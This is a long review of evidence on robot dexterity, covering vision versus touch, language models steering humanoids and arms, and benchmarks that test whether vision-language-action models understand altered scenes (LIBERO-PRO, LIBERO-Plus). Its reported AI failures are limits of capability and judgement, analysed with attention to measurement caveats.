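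Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she couldn't do what many factory workers do. His example was reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, telling several unseen objects apart and pulling out the right one. This is a better example than the match, because a person without touch could never learn to do it by looking.

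Physical Intelligence agrees with part of Brooks's diagnosis. It explains Moravec's paradox as a shortage of data, since people don't write down how to scrub a pan and couldn't describe it well if they tried. Physical Intelligence and Brooks disagree about whether camera images and joint positions from teleoperated robots are enough, or whether the data also has to include touch.

### Seeing force through a camera

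Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without them. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes his later admission that he was wrong: "PI solved all of them with pure vision and pincer grippers."

The robots probably managed this with cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. Scientific American quotes Holson as explaining that such a camera can see the rubber on the fingers bend, and the knife flex as it presses into the bread. Suppose the rubber bends by one millimetre for each newton of force, about the weight of a small apple. A camera that can detect a movement of 0.2 millimetres could then measure force to within about 0.2 newtons. The soft finger and the camera together work as a simple touch sensor, even though the robot receives only images.

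This is strong evidence against the broad form of Brooks's conclusion, that visual data can't be enough to learn dexterous tasks. He was right that force matters for a task like spreading, but he wrongly assumed that a robot would need a separate sense to learn about it.

The evidence against Brooks's narrower argument is weaker. He was mainly criticising Tesla's and Figure's plans to train robots on videos of people. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on demonstrations that operators gave by controlling the robots, so the recordings included the robots' movements and showed how their rubber fingers bent. In a video of a person making a sandwich, the hand differs from the robot's and often hides its contact with the food. Roboticist Ken Goldberg, quoted by Scientific American, says that pictures of people doing things don't contain the detailed motions, and that getting from two dimensions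 to three is generally very hard. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its larger models had begun to benefit from human video, so this limit may be partly temporary, but its Olympic results don't test whether robots can learn from such video.

A camera also can't see into a bag, and usually can't see the far side of an object the robot is holding. At 30 frames a second, it can't properly record any vibration faster than 15 cycles a second, so it will miss much of the trembling a person feels when a glass starts to slip. The robot can react once the glass has visibly moved, but that may be too late for a wet plate, even if the same delay is acceptable when handling a sock.

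The tasks still unclaimed in early 2026 suggest that the shape of the hand was a bigger obstacle than a lack of touch. Physical Intelligence said its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and physically couldn't peel an orange. Turning a key around in one hand requires fingers that can move separately. If Xingdong Era's robot really did peel the orange by hand, a better hand may have been enough without touch sensing. Machine Heart credits the result to pretraining, visual attention and faster planning, and doesn't mention touch sensors.

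None of the first fifteen tasks has required a robot to find something by feel. An evaluator could easily test this by putting a key, a coin and a pen in an opaque bag and asking the robot for the key. A robot that relied on cameras would probably have to empty the bag onto a table. That would be sensible at home, but it would not show that the robot had a human hand's abilities.

### Hands with touch sensors

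Some developers have meanwhile added touch sensing. In early 2026, Figure demonstrated its Helix 02 model on a humanoid with touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, the robot autonomously carried out 61 actions in a four-minute task, using its hips and feet as well as its hands. The article credits touch for some of the dexterity but gives no success rate. Figure would have to run the same tasks with the touch sensors switched off to find out how much touch contributed.

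A robot can also have touch sensors that its policy doesn't use, as Atlas did in its 2025 parts-sorting work.

Suppliers of robot hands naturally think touch is important. *Vision-only manipulation is hitting a wall* (Duchaine, 2026), a post on the website of the gripper maker Robotiq, argues that vision can guide a hand to an object but that touch is needed to sense what happens next. It cites laboratory work from around 2016 in which vibration sensors detected slipping with 92 percent accuracy and predicted failed grasps with 83 percent.

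The slip result supports Brooks's point that touch carries useful information. The figure for failed grasps is hard to interpret without knowing how often grasps failed. If nine grasps in ten succeeded, a program that always predicted success would be right 90 percent of the time. Neither figure measures how many objects a robot kept from falling.

Recording touch for training is harder than adding a sensor. Brooks describes a promising device from an MIT group, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches. Brooks first wrote that the glove also stimulated the wearer's fingertips, but later corrected this to say that the wearer feels only the forces at the joints. Even this device falls well short of recording what a person feels when lighting a match.

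Apollo's success rates with five-fingered hands were mostly somewhat below Physical Intelligence's average with pincers. The tasks and robots differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is little evidence yet that more fingers alone make a robot more dependable.

### Practice on real robots

Small errors build up in imitation learning, and a sense of touch wouldn't necessarily fix that. If a gripper closes a few millimetres off, the sock hangs at an angle that appears in none of the demonstrations, so the robot's next movement is worse. Physical Intelligence says this is why it's fairly easy to get a vision-language-action model to succeed some of the time but quite hard to make it reliable.

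Its answer is reinforcement learning on real robots. The company's π*0.6 model, announced in November 2025, learns from its own attempts at a task, including its mistakes. Practice gives the robot information that demonstrations lack. If an operator never tears a paper towel, the demonstrations don't show how much force would tear one. A robot that practises will tear some, and can learn from the images which movements led to the tears. In principle, it can learn how much force to use without anyone recording human touch.

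The company's next model, π0.7, followed in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) attributes "emergent capabilities" to the model. According to The Decoder, a single π0.7 model did as well at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes as the versions of π*0.6 that had each practised one of those jobs. The company trained π0.7 on failed and slow attempts as well as good ones, labelled by quality so that the model could learn from the bad attempts without copying them.

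π0.7 partly meets Brooks's second objection. While it is working, another model generates pictures of what the next stage of the task should look like, such as a shirt with one sleeve folded in, and the robot tries to match them. It follows a rough plan and adjusts its movements as it goes, as Brooks thinks people do, but it adjusts them by sight.

In the most striking result, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts successfully 80 percent of the time, although nobody had collected folding data on it. The model had learned folding on other robots, so only the robot's body was new. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) also reports the "first signs" of the model combining skills from different tasks, for instance to use kitchen appliances it had not trained on. That would be closer to general skill, and the company is right to word the claim cautiously.

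The results contradict the claim that learned policies can't become more reliable or more general without touch, but not yet for the hardest hand skills. Making espresso and building boxes were not on Holson's list, and the only folding task there, an inside-out T-shirt, was a bronze-level task. Physical Intelligence has mentioned reinforcement learning as a way to improve its 52 percent average success rate. If it repeated the ten tasks after such practice and published a success rate for each, we would know whether the failures came from too little practice or from something the cameras couldn't see.

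### How Brooks scores himself

Brooks has published dated predictions since 1 January 2018 and reviews them every year. In 2018, he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. Ten days after Physical Intelligence published its results, Brooks (2026) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that there had been good progress with suction grippers but very slow progress with jointed hands, and wrote that "learning methods have failed to accelerate performance". His assessment doesn't strictly conflict with the company's results, because he was writing about jointed hands and the company had used pincers, but in his review of hands he doesn't discuss how much the company had just done with pincers.

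Looking back at his own argument, he remained confident, for at least the next ten years, that companies were collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He was less sure of a further claim, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether.

Parts of the same scorecard were too harsh. Brooks wrote that many humanoid companies' robots had demonstrated no practical work and had batteries that lasted minutes. By then, Figure's robot had spent months loading parts at BMW, and the Atlas that Boston Dynamics unveiled that month runs for hours on a charge. Brooks had better grounds for objecting that companies showed autonomous handling on video but used teleoperation in live demonstrations.

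In the summer of 2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* left his forecast about robot hands undecided. He declared two other forecasts correct ahead of time because he saw no chance that anyone would deploy, before 2028, either a robot that could give elderly people several kinds of physical help or one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. He also now doubted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would be on sale by 2030, the earliest date he had forecast, because no laboratory had demonstrated one.

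Brooks's newest forecast for hands is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he adds that it may improve markedly by then. The forecast will be hard to score because he doesn't define "pathetic" with a number. A robot that turned 95 out of 100 unfamiliar socks inside out, at a third of a person's speed, would be very useful in a laundry, but Brooks could still reasonably call its hands pathetic if it couldn't find a key in a bag.

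## Language models controlling a humanoid

A robot can land a somersault without any information about household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. General-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, can explain these tasks in detail, but they learned mainly from text and images, not from moving a body. In 2025 and 2026 several groups connected such models to robots, and their results help distinguish knowledge of a task from the physical ability to do it.

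The experiments usually run in a loop. The model receives an instruction, a camera image and readings from the robot, then writes a command. Other software carries it out and returns a new image. Commands range from a force for every motor to just a walking speed and direction, which a separate trained controller turns into leg movements.

### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, removed nearly all the physical difficulty. The robot had wheels and no arms, and could already map rooms and avoid obstacles. The language model could make it drive, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photo or message people. The task was to find the delivery bag that probably held butter, take it to someone and wait until they picked it up.

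Each model tried six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent, while three people who operated the robot through the same tools averaged 95 percent. Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, Google's planner built for robots, completed 27 percent. Models often planned straight routes through walls. When the person who wanted the butter had left their usual spot, no model detected this and asked where they were. In one trial, Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove the robot back to its charger six seconds later.

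These failures came from poor planning and judgement, since the robot needed hardly any physical skill. Navigation has improved since then. The robotics company Galbot tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in simulated buildings. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that the model followed written directions to the goal in 46 of 50 attempts on one set of routes and 39 of 50 on another. It also found a named kind of object in 41 of 50 attempts in one set of buildings and 28 of 50 in another, though often after long detours. These tests did not check whether a model would now wait for somebody to take the butter.

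### Driving the joints or supervising a controller

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared several ways of connecting a language model to a robot. It tested twelve models in simulation on a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12, and an arm, and included some informal trials on a real Go2. A model could command the motors step by step, write a program to control them, train a policy by reinforcement learning, or supervise a policy somebody else had trained. Most settings had 35 trials per model, and the main arm tests had 200.

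| Robot | What the model did | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 humanoid | Commanded motors, wrote a program or trained a policy | Never stood up from the floor |
| Go2 | Wrote a balancing program | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Go2 | Steered a ready-made walking policy | 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Arm | Commanded the gripper's movements | Completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
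| Arm | Supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) | Completed far more, but fewer than the VLA alone |

In the last row, the language models supervised a VLA, which proposed each arm movement for them to accept, change or replace. On 40 tasks the VLA already knew, every language model made the results worse. Claude Mythos Preview, which was best at commanding the arm on its own, worsened them more than some weaker models did because it overrode too many good proposals.

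On three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant share by supervising it. A supervised robot's score therefore partly reflects the controller's ability, and running the controller without the language model shows what the model adds.

Berman and colleagues report that language models controlling a humanoid made progress only when a pretrained policy handled the low-level physics. In the Galbot Team's tests, GPT-6 Astra, with trained whole-body controllers handling the movement, beat the published results of three reinforcement learning methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks.

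### Why the joints are so hard to control

Language models are far too slow to balance a robot. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. A stiff 1.3-metre robot that starts one degree off vertical will tip to 45 degrees in roughly 1.4 seconds, so it would fall before the next command arrived.

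The models' slowness doesn't fully explain the failure. The researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command, and the G1 still never stood up. Programs written by the models also avoid the delay, because they run at full speed once finished, but none of them got the G1 up either.

Another obstacle is that the model has to produce many values that are consistent with each other. The Galbot Team let GPT-6 Astra plan a G1's walking movements, while a trained controller tried to follow the plan. Each half-second of movement took 25 frames of 65 values, or 1,625 numbers. If the trunk is supposed to move forward at half a metre a second, a planted foot has to move backward relative to the trunk at the same speed, or the robot will slip or step on the spot.

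A planner trained for this job reached the goal in 13 seconds. GPT-6 Astra failed five times, although it had notes on its earlier failures and, by the last attempt, an example of a walking movement. On that attempt the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but ended 6.5 metres from the goal, short of the main obstacles. Those 30 seconds took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in total. Steering a ready-made walking policy takes three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

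The form of the command also affects how well a model controls arms. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared three forms on simulated two-armed tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 9.7 percent of the time when it set joint angles, 15.6 percent when it set a position for the gripper and software calculated the joint angles, and 18.1 percent when it gave a direction and distance for the gripper to move. Camera images show roughly how far the gripper is from an object, but converting that distance into seven joint angles takes a good deal of geometry.

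Finally, the model gets little feedback from the body. A trained policy gets new sensor readings dozens of times a second, so it can respond when a foot begins to slip. A language model gets only a snapshot between decisions and may miss the whole slip. It also struggles to keep track of simple facts about position, many of which people get from their inner ear and joints without trying. Berman and colleagues found that a compass reading improved navigation in every configuration they tested, while most extra visual aids did little. For the arm, a cursor that showed the object and distance at a chosen point raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6 to 32 percent.

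To help Claude Opus 4.6 steer the real Go2, researchers drew a mark at the centre of the robot's camera image. The model detected a small bin but wrongly concluded that it was safely to the left of the mark. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

By November 2026, newer models were completing whole tasks with a simulated G1. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test in which a language model controls the robot by writing and running code. The robot has a head camera and two three-fingered hands.

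For each task, the model gets five practice attempts and then ten scored ones. Every scored attempt has a different room, lighting and layout, and different task details, such as another melody to play. Only the notes and code the model wrote during practice carry over. An attempt scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. With partial credit, their average scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Results varied widely by task.

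| Task | What counts as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to a goal | The robot arrives without moving a package | Every model, every time |
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the melody | GPT-6.2 Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully on a cart, with the hand open | GPT-6.2 Astra: 10 of 10 |
| Chess, box to shelf, pour-over coffee, watering plants | Varies; for coffee, at least 150 ml through the dripper and at most 5% spilled | GPT-6.2 Astra: 16 to 21 of 40 in total |
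| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away | All models: 5 dishes in 90 attempts |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got a single item in |

Of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, 40 came from its four perfect tasks and none from laundry. The other 21 came from dishes and the four middle tasks. At most five were from dishes, so at least 16 were from the middle tasks.

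Any of these models could write sensible instructions for loading a washing machine, so the laundry result clearly shows that a model can describe a task correctly without being able to carry it out. Playing the piano also takes some knowledge, but once the model has determined which keys to press, the hand only has to push down in the right places. To load the washing machine, the robot has to grip the clothes, lift them off a chair without dropping a sleeve, and push them through a round opening.

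The perfect walking record suggests that a ready-made controller moved the legs, because language models that had to produce the G1's whole-body movements themselves could neither get it up off the floor nor walk it reliably to a goal. If so, the test measured only where the models sent the robot.

The most impressive part is how little practice GPT-6.2 Astra needed. Physical Intelligence used hours of human demonstrations to teach its robots each household chore. Astra learned from five attempts of its own, with no change to the model, to fit a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. It then succeeded in all ten attempts in new scenes. This is stronger evidence of transfer than success in the room where it practised, but it isn't evidence that the model can do a task without practice.

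### Real contact

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, without giving it demonstrations. Real hardware can add problems that simulation leaves out, such as hands wearing out and plugs not fitting their sockets exactly as specified. People gave it written information about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes hints about where to grasp. Trials could normally last up to an hour, and an operator held an emergency stop throughout.

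The model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials at picking up and placing rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm, and never inserted a plug in 11 trials across three robots. A real G1 picked up an object and dropped it in the right place in two of three trials, and turned, approached a target and stopped in all three. The researchers tested these two tasks separately. Existing controllers ran the robot's motors. Three trials of each task are too few to measure how reliable the humanoid is, but they show that a language model can direct a real one.

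In simulation, the researchers could also give the model up to ten times the normal number of steps, which roughly tripled its success on one difficult set of tasks. A real robot can't always keep trying, because a hard collision may trigger its protective stop or a part may roll off the table and out of reach.

Results on real arms are nonetheless improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid trials.

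### Whether reasoning plus a controller is enough

The case for calling this combination general physical intelligence begins with the fact that people don't consciously control each ankle muscle while carrying soup across a room. Reflexes and practised skills do that for them, without making them any less capable. By the same reasoning, a walking controller can do it for a robot.

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GPT Astra to control a real G1. The model stores the locations of objects in a room and calls ready-made skills, including walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had not been in before, the robot gathered coffee bags in one place and threw out cartons that had gone bad. It also fetched medicine that was out of view when a person asked for it. The researchers had not trained anything for that kitchen. An acrobatic policy could not have done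 any of this, because it cannot represent a request for medicine.

In the Galbot Team's simulated kitchen tests, a language model was better than a VLA at working out unfamiliar jobs but worse at movements the VLA had practised. On combinations of tasks absent from its training, the VLA, π0.5, succeeded in 1 of 25 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, commanding the robot without the VLA, succeeded in 14. On single tasks the VLA had trained on, it led by 13 successes to 7.

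Language models can also detect and correct some of their own errors. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), a robot was putting a square onto a peg when contact pushed the peg out of place. GPT-6 Astra detected the change and reached further to continue. In another experiment, one of a robot's arms was holding a flower that blocked that arm's camera from viewing the vase. The model moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the opening, then put the flower in. People who teleoperate robots rarely do this because they can usually look at the vase themselves, so a policy trained on their recordings would have few examples to copy.

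Sceptics think language models don't address the hard part of robotics. Rodney Brooks, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, said that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Benjie Holson told Scientific American that he used to be fairly dubious about language models in robotics because they were good at ordering the steps of a task, which is the easy part. Brooks's claim now looks too strong, since general-purpose models can direct a gripper well enough to tie a knot, but it has some merit when it comes to controlling fingers. In another Galbot test, a simulated hand had to keep a block turning at a set speed. A policy trained for the job was on target 63.5 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 4.4 percent. Neither dropped the block, but GPT-6 Astra could hardly shift its grip.

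Some of the models' errors come from misjudging the scene, which a better hand controller wouldn't fix. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. By the definition of understanding used for the other robots, the model was tracking how the scene looked rather than whether anything was holding the mug up.

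Researchers also disagree about whether one large model could eventually both reason well and produce good movements. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich calls this "totally possible". Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a smaller model for when the internet connection fails.

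The division of labour itself seems a poor reason to deny that a robot has general ability. The more serious problem is that the argument depends on a good controller, which engineers have for walking but not yet for hands. A robot like Huh and colleagues' can combine its skills in new ways, but if its library has no skill for tying a rubbish bag, either the language model has to direct the fingers itself or a person has to add the skill. For now, such a system can plan a much wider range of tasks than it can carry out with its hands.

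Language models now hold the top two places in a ranking of robot policies, ahead of every model built specifically for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). If progress continues at its pace since September, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. Playground sells robot evaluations, and its forecast extrapolates from only three months of progress. Even if the forecast is right, $12 per task would be expensive for household chores such as putting away a load of dishes.

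## Changing the scene: do robot models understand what they are doing?

GPT-6 Astra's mistaken conclusion that a mug was hanging on a peg was easy to spot because the mug ended up on the table. It is harder to detect when a robot succeeds for the wrong reason. A robot that picks up the right can of soup every time may recognise the can, or it may have learned to reach for the spot where the soup always stands. An evaluator can find out which by moving the can and watching where the robot reaches.

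These experiments keep the task the same, change one thing and check whether the robot's behaviour changes correctly. They test for understanding under the working definition, provided the robot wasn't trained for the change.

### When the old movement still works

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, call a change to the scene a nuisance change if the same movement still works, as when someone dims the lights. They call it counterfactual if it requires a different movement, as when the soup and the ketchup swap places. A robot that has only memorised its movements can pass a nuisance test but will fail a counterfactual one.

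Suppose a robot has learned to put a can of soup in a basket. The table lists eight changes, roughly in order of expected difficulty, and what should happen with each of the five ways of producing a movement.

| Change | Script or motion tracking | Teleoperation | Policy for one task | Policy for many tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimmer light | Works | Works | May fail | Usually works |
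| Can 10 cm away | Misses | Adjusts | Adjusts, within the trained range | Adjusts, within the trained range |
| Camera at a new angle | Works | Adjusts | Probably fails | Works if training varied the camera |
| Carton instead of a can | Same grip as before | Adjusts | Probably fails | May work |
| New room, same table | Works | Works | May fail | May work |
| Reworded request | Works | Works | Works | Usually works |
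| Request for the ketchup | Takes the soup | Takes the ketchup | Takes the soup | Takes the ketchup, if it links words to objects |
| Can ten times heavier | Same grip as before | Adjusts, if the operator can feel the load | Same grip, unless training varied weight | Same grip, unless training varied weight |

A script with no information about the can should still succeed under half of these changes, so a model that has only memorised its movements can look robust when its results are averaged over many kinds of change.

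Rewording the instruction is an especially misleading test, because a model that ignores the instruction can seem more robust than one that uses it. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), the success of a policy called ACT hardly changed when testers paraphrased the instruction, left it out or replaced it with random words, probably because ACT ignores the instruction altogether. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which does use the instruction, did worse the further the wording was from its training.

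### LIBERO-PRO: moved objects and new tasks

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and most VLA developers report scores on it. Its four main groups contain ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task for training and 50 starting layouts for testing. The test layouts hardly differ from the training ones. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) measured how much the target object's position varies in the group where the arm picks up a named object. In six of the ten tasks the object never moves across the 50 tests, and in the other four it moves by less than two centimetres. A model can therefore learn to associate an object's name with a position, according to *ManipScope* (2026).

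In October 2025, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, altered these tasks in five ways and ran each altered task 50 times. By their account, the VLAs they tested succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the standard tasks. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reproduce the benchmark's leaderboard next to the scores of their own model. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the success rates are:

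| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects look different | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Reworded instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Different surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |
| Objects swap places | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The three older models did well when their old movements still worked and mostly failed otherwise. In one trial, Zhou and colleagues put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing normally stood and asked for the salad dressing, and the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its hand on empty air. When they typed "xxx" as the instruction, it went for the dressing as usual.

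The near-zero scores for a different task are at least partly misleading. LIBERO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, and the altered files kept their old names. Some models may therefore have been given the old instruction but scored on the new task, so that following the instruction counted as failure. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which leaderboard scores this affected. They cite a re-evaluation from an online discussion thread in which π0.5's score on different tasks rose from 4 to 26 percent when it was given the correct instruction. Chen and colleagues also corrected the problem, and their results for π0.5 average 26 percent on different tasks and 27 percent when objects swap places. That is still a steep fall, but π0.5 makes more use of instructions than the leaderboard suggests.

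### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

The other benchmark from that month, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. It varies more things, mostly by smaller amounts. The paper didn't test π0.5, but *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that model's scores. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA. On the unaltered tasks, these three models succeed 94 to 97 percent of the time.

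| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Background | 81% | 93% | 95% |
| Noise in the camera image | 79% | 76% | 90% |
| Objects added or moved | 69% | 74% | 86% |
| Reworded instruction | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Camera angle or distance | 14% | 56% | 75% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 6% | 32% | 78% |
| All variants | 54% | 70% | 86% |

Moving the camera hurt performance far more than one might expect. Although nothing on the table has moved, everything appears in a different place in the image, and a model that has seen only one viewpoint has learned which movements to make from that view. A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the hand. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials.

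Two changes made together also hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects would predict. Moving a robot to a new home would change the light, the background, the objects and often the camera height at once.

LIBERO-Plus also has a flaw in its instructions. Ide and colleagues found that the software adds stray text to 85 percent of them, so a request for soup might end with "followed by view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". One could reasonably object that people don't talk to robots like that. Removing the text raised the scores of two small models by up to 52 points but changed those of the other eight by at most 8 points, so most of the models are fragile even without the stray text.

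### Following the habit instead of the request

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69 percent of the time on standard LIBERO, and π0.5 52 percent. In most LIBERO scenes the robot has only ever had one task, so it can tell what to do from the scene alone. In the group where ten tasks share a single scene, both models fell to about 10 percent, roughly what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten. The result shows that the models often didn't need the instruction, but it doesn't show that they were unable to use it.

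A request that conflicts with the habit is more informative. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for familiar scenes, such as picking up an object that had previously been in the background. π0.5 completed the requested task 13 percent of the time and the old task 61 percent of the time. OpenVLA-OFT almost never did what it was asked. In one group of tasks, removing the familiar object from the scene doubled the average success rate of three models, from 20 to 40 percent. The models evidently had more of the necessary skill than they showed with the familiar object present.

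The same thing happened on a real arm. The researchers set out three identical white cups and trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and a single demonstration for each of the others. When they asked for the left cup, the robot touched it in only 2 of 10 trials. When they asked for the right cup, it touched that one in only 3 of 10.

They then found a way to strengthen the effect of the instruction without retraining the model that follows it:

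a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the movement the VLA proposes with the instruction, a₀ is the movement proposed from the images alone, and ω sets how heavily to weight the difference. If the hand would go straight ahead without an instruction and 4 centimetres to the right with one, setting ω to 1.5 sends it 6 centimetres to the right. With a separately trained model supplying a₀, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13 to 22 percent in simulation, and by an average of 17 percentage points on the real arm. So in some of the failed attempts, the instruction was already influencing the model's movements, but too weakly to override what it had learned to do in similar scenes.

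Chen and colleagues examined 381 attempts by π0.5 at altered tasks. In 69 percent of them it carried out a familiar task, or parts of one, usually quite smoothly. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27 percent, and its movements became incoherent in only 4 percent. Sometimes a new instruction triggered a different task from training, so the wording affected what the robot did but led to the wrong behaviour.

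In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and moved both slightly. In all nine trials, the hand adjusted to the shift and went to the object that was now near the requested object's usual place. A robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed it. π0.5 therefore used vision to locate the object there, but not to check whether it was the right one.

This helps explain why π0.5 fails more often the farther an object has moved. In tests by Singh and Kanjilal, it succeeded in over 90 percent of attempts when the object had moved 7 centimetres, about 60 percent at 14 centimetres, 7 to 11 percent at 28, and never at 35. Some of the model's apparent blindness to these changes also comes from how the evaluator runs it. With objects moved by 4 to 12 centimetres, Ide and colleagues raised π0.5's success from 40 to 90 percent by having it take a new image every half second instead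 of every two and a half seconds.

### Training on varied scenes

The newer models are much less fragile. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 97 percent on the standard tasks and, with no extra training, 80 percent on the altered ones. Progress on swapped objects has been even faster, and much of it comes from varying the training scenes.

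Singh and Kanjilal generated more than 130,000 simulated demonstrations with the furniture and objects in random places. They also gave their model a list of the objects and their positions. It did nearly three times as well as π0.5 when objects swapped places. But they didn't vary how the objects looked in training, and the model did worse than π0.5 when the objects' appearance changed. Fei and colleagues also saw uneven results when they retrained OpenVLA-OFT on varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56 to 93 percent with a moved camera, but only from 22 to 30 percent with a different starting pose for the arm.

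In the clearest comparison, run on a real robot arm, Chen and colleagues trained one model on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts. With objects in places neither model had trained on, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training the second on matched pairs of scenes raised its successes to 35. The result is relevant to companies whose operators record the same job hundreds of times at one workstation.

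Fine-tuning for a single job can also remove flexibility that a model already had. Ide and colleagues gave π0.5 further training on one LIBERO task. Its success rate in the standard layouts was 100 percent before and after, but its success rate with the object moved fell from 93 to 35 percent. Apollo's 96 percent at Mercedes-Benz came after a few weeks of training for that job, and that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the training made it less flexible too.

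Language models that write robot programs now do best. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 5.5 and averages 99 percent on 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks. But *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) explains that, for three of the four groups, ASPIRE develops a separate program for each task under each change, after debugging it on 15 practice layouts. The result is good evidence that the system can solve such problems with practice, but weak evidence of how it would handle a change it was meeting for the first time.

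Varied training raises a problem for the working definition. Once a developer has trained a robot on thousands of layouts, moving the soup is no longer an untrained kind of change. The robot is still more capable, since it can now find the can almost anywhere on the table, but evaluators have to look for evidence of understanding in other kinds of change. The same was true of Atlas after its operators had demonstrated what to do about a closed lid.

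### Altered scenes for humanoids

Tests on humanoids are smaller, and they mostly make mild changes to the scene. *VIRGO* (2026) describes a humanoid that follows a recorded motion but also uses its sensors to detect the shapes of nearby objects. With one recording, it handled two sizes of box, a bucket and a rubbish bin, and could start from somewhat different positions. Plain motion tracking would be expected to manage less, but the object has to stay within the robot's view and reach.

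*HAF-VLA* (2026) reports partial-credit scores for a real humanoid. Dimming the lights lowered its score for carrying a box by only 3 points, to 83, but placing an unfamiliar office chair near its path to the laundry lowered its laundry score by 27 points, to 40. The chair lowered the π0.5 model's score by the same amount.

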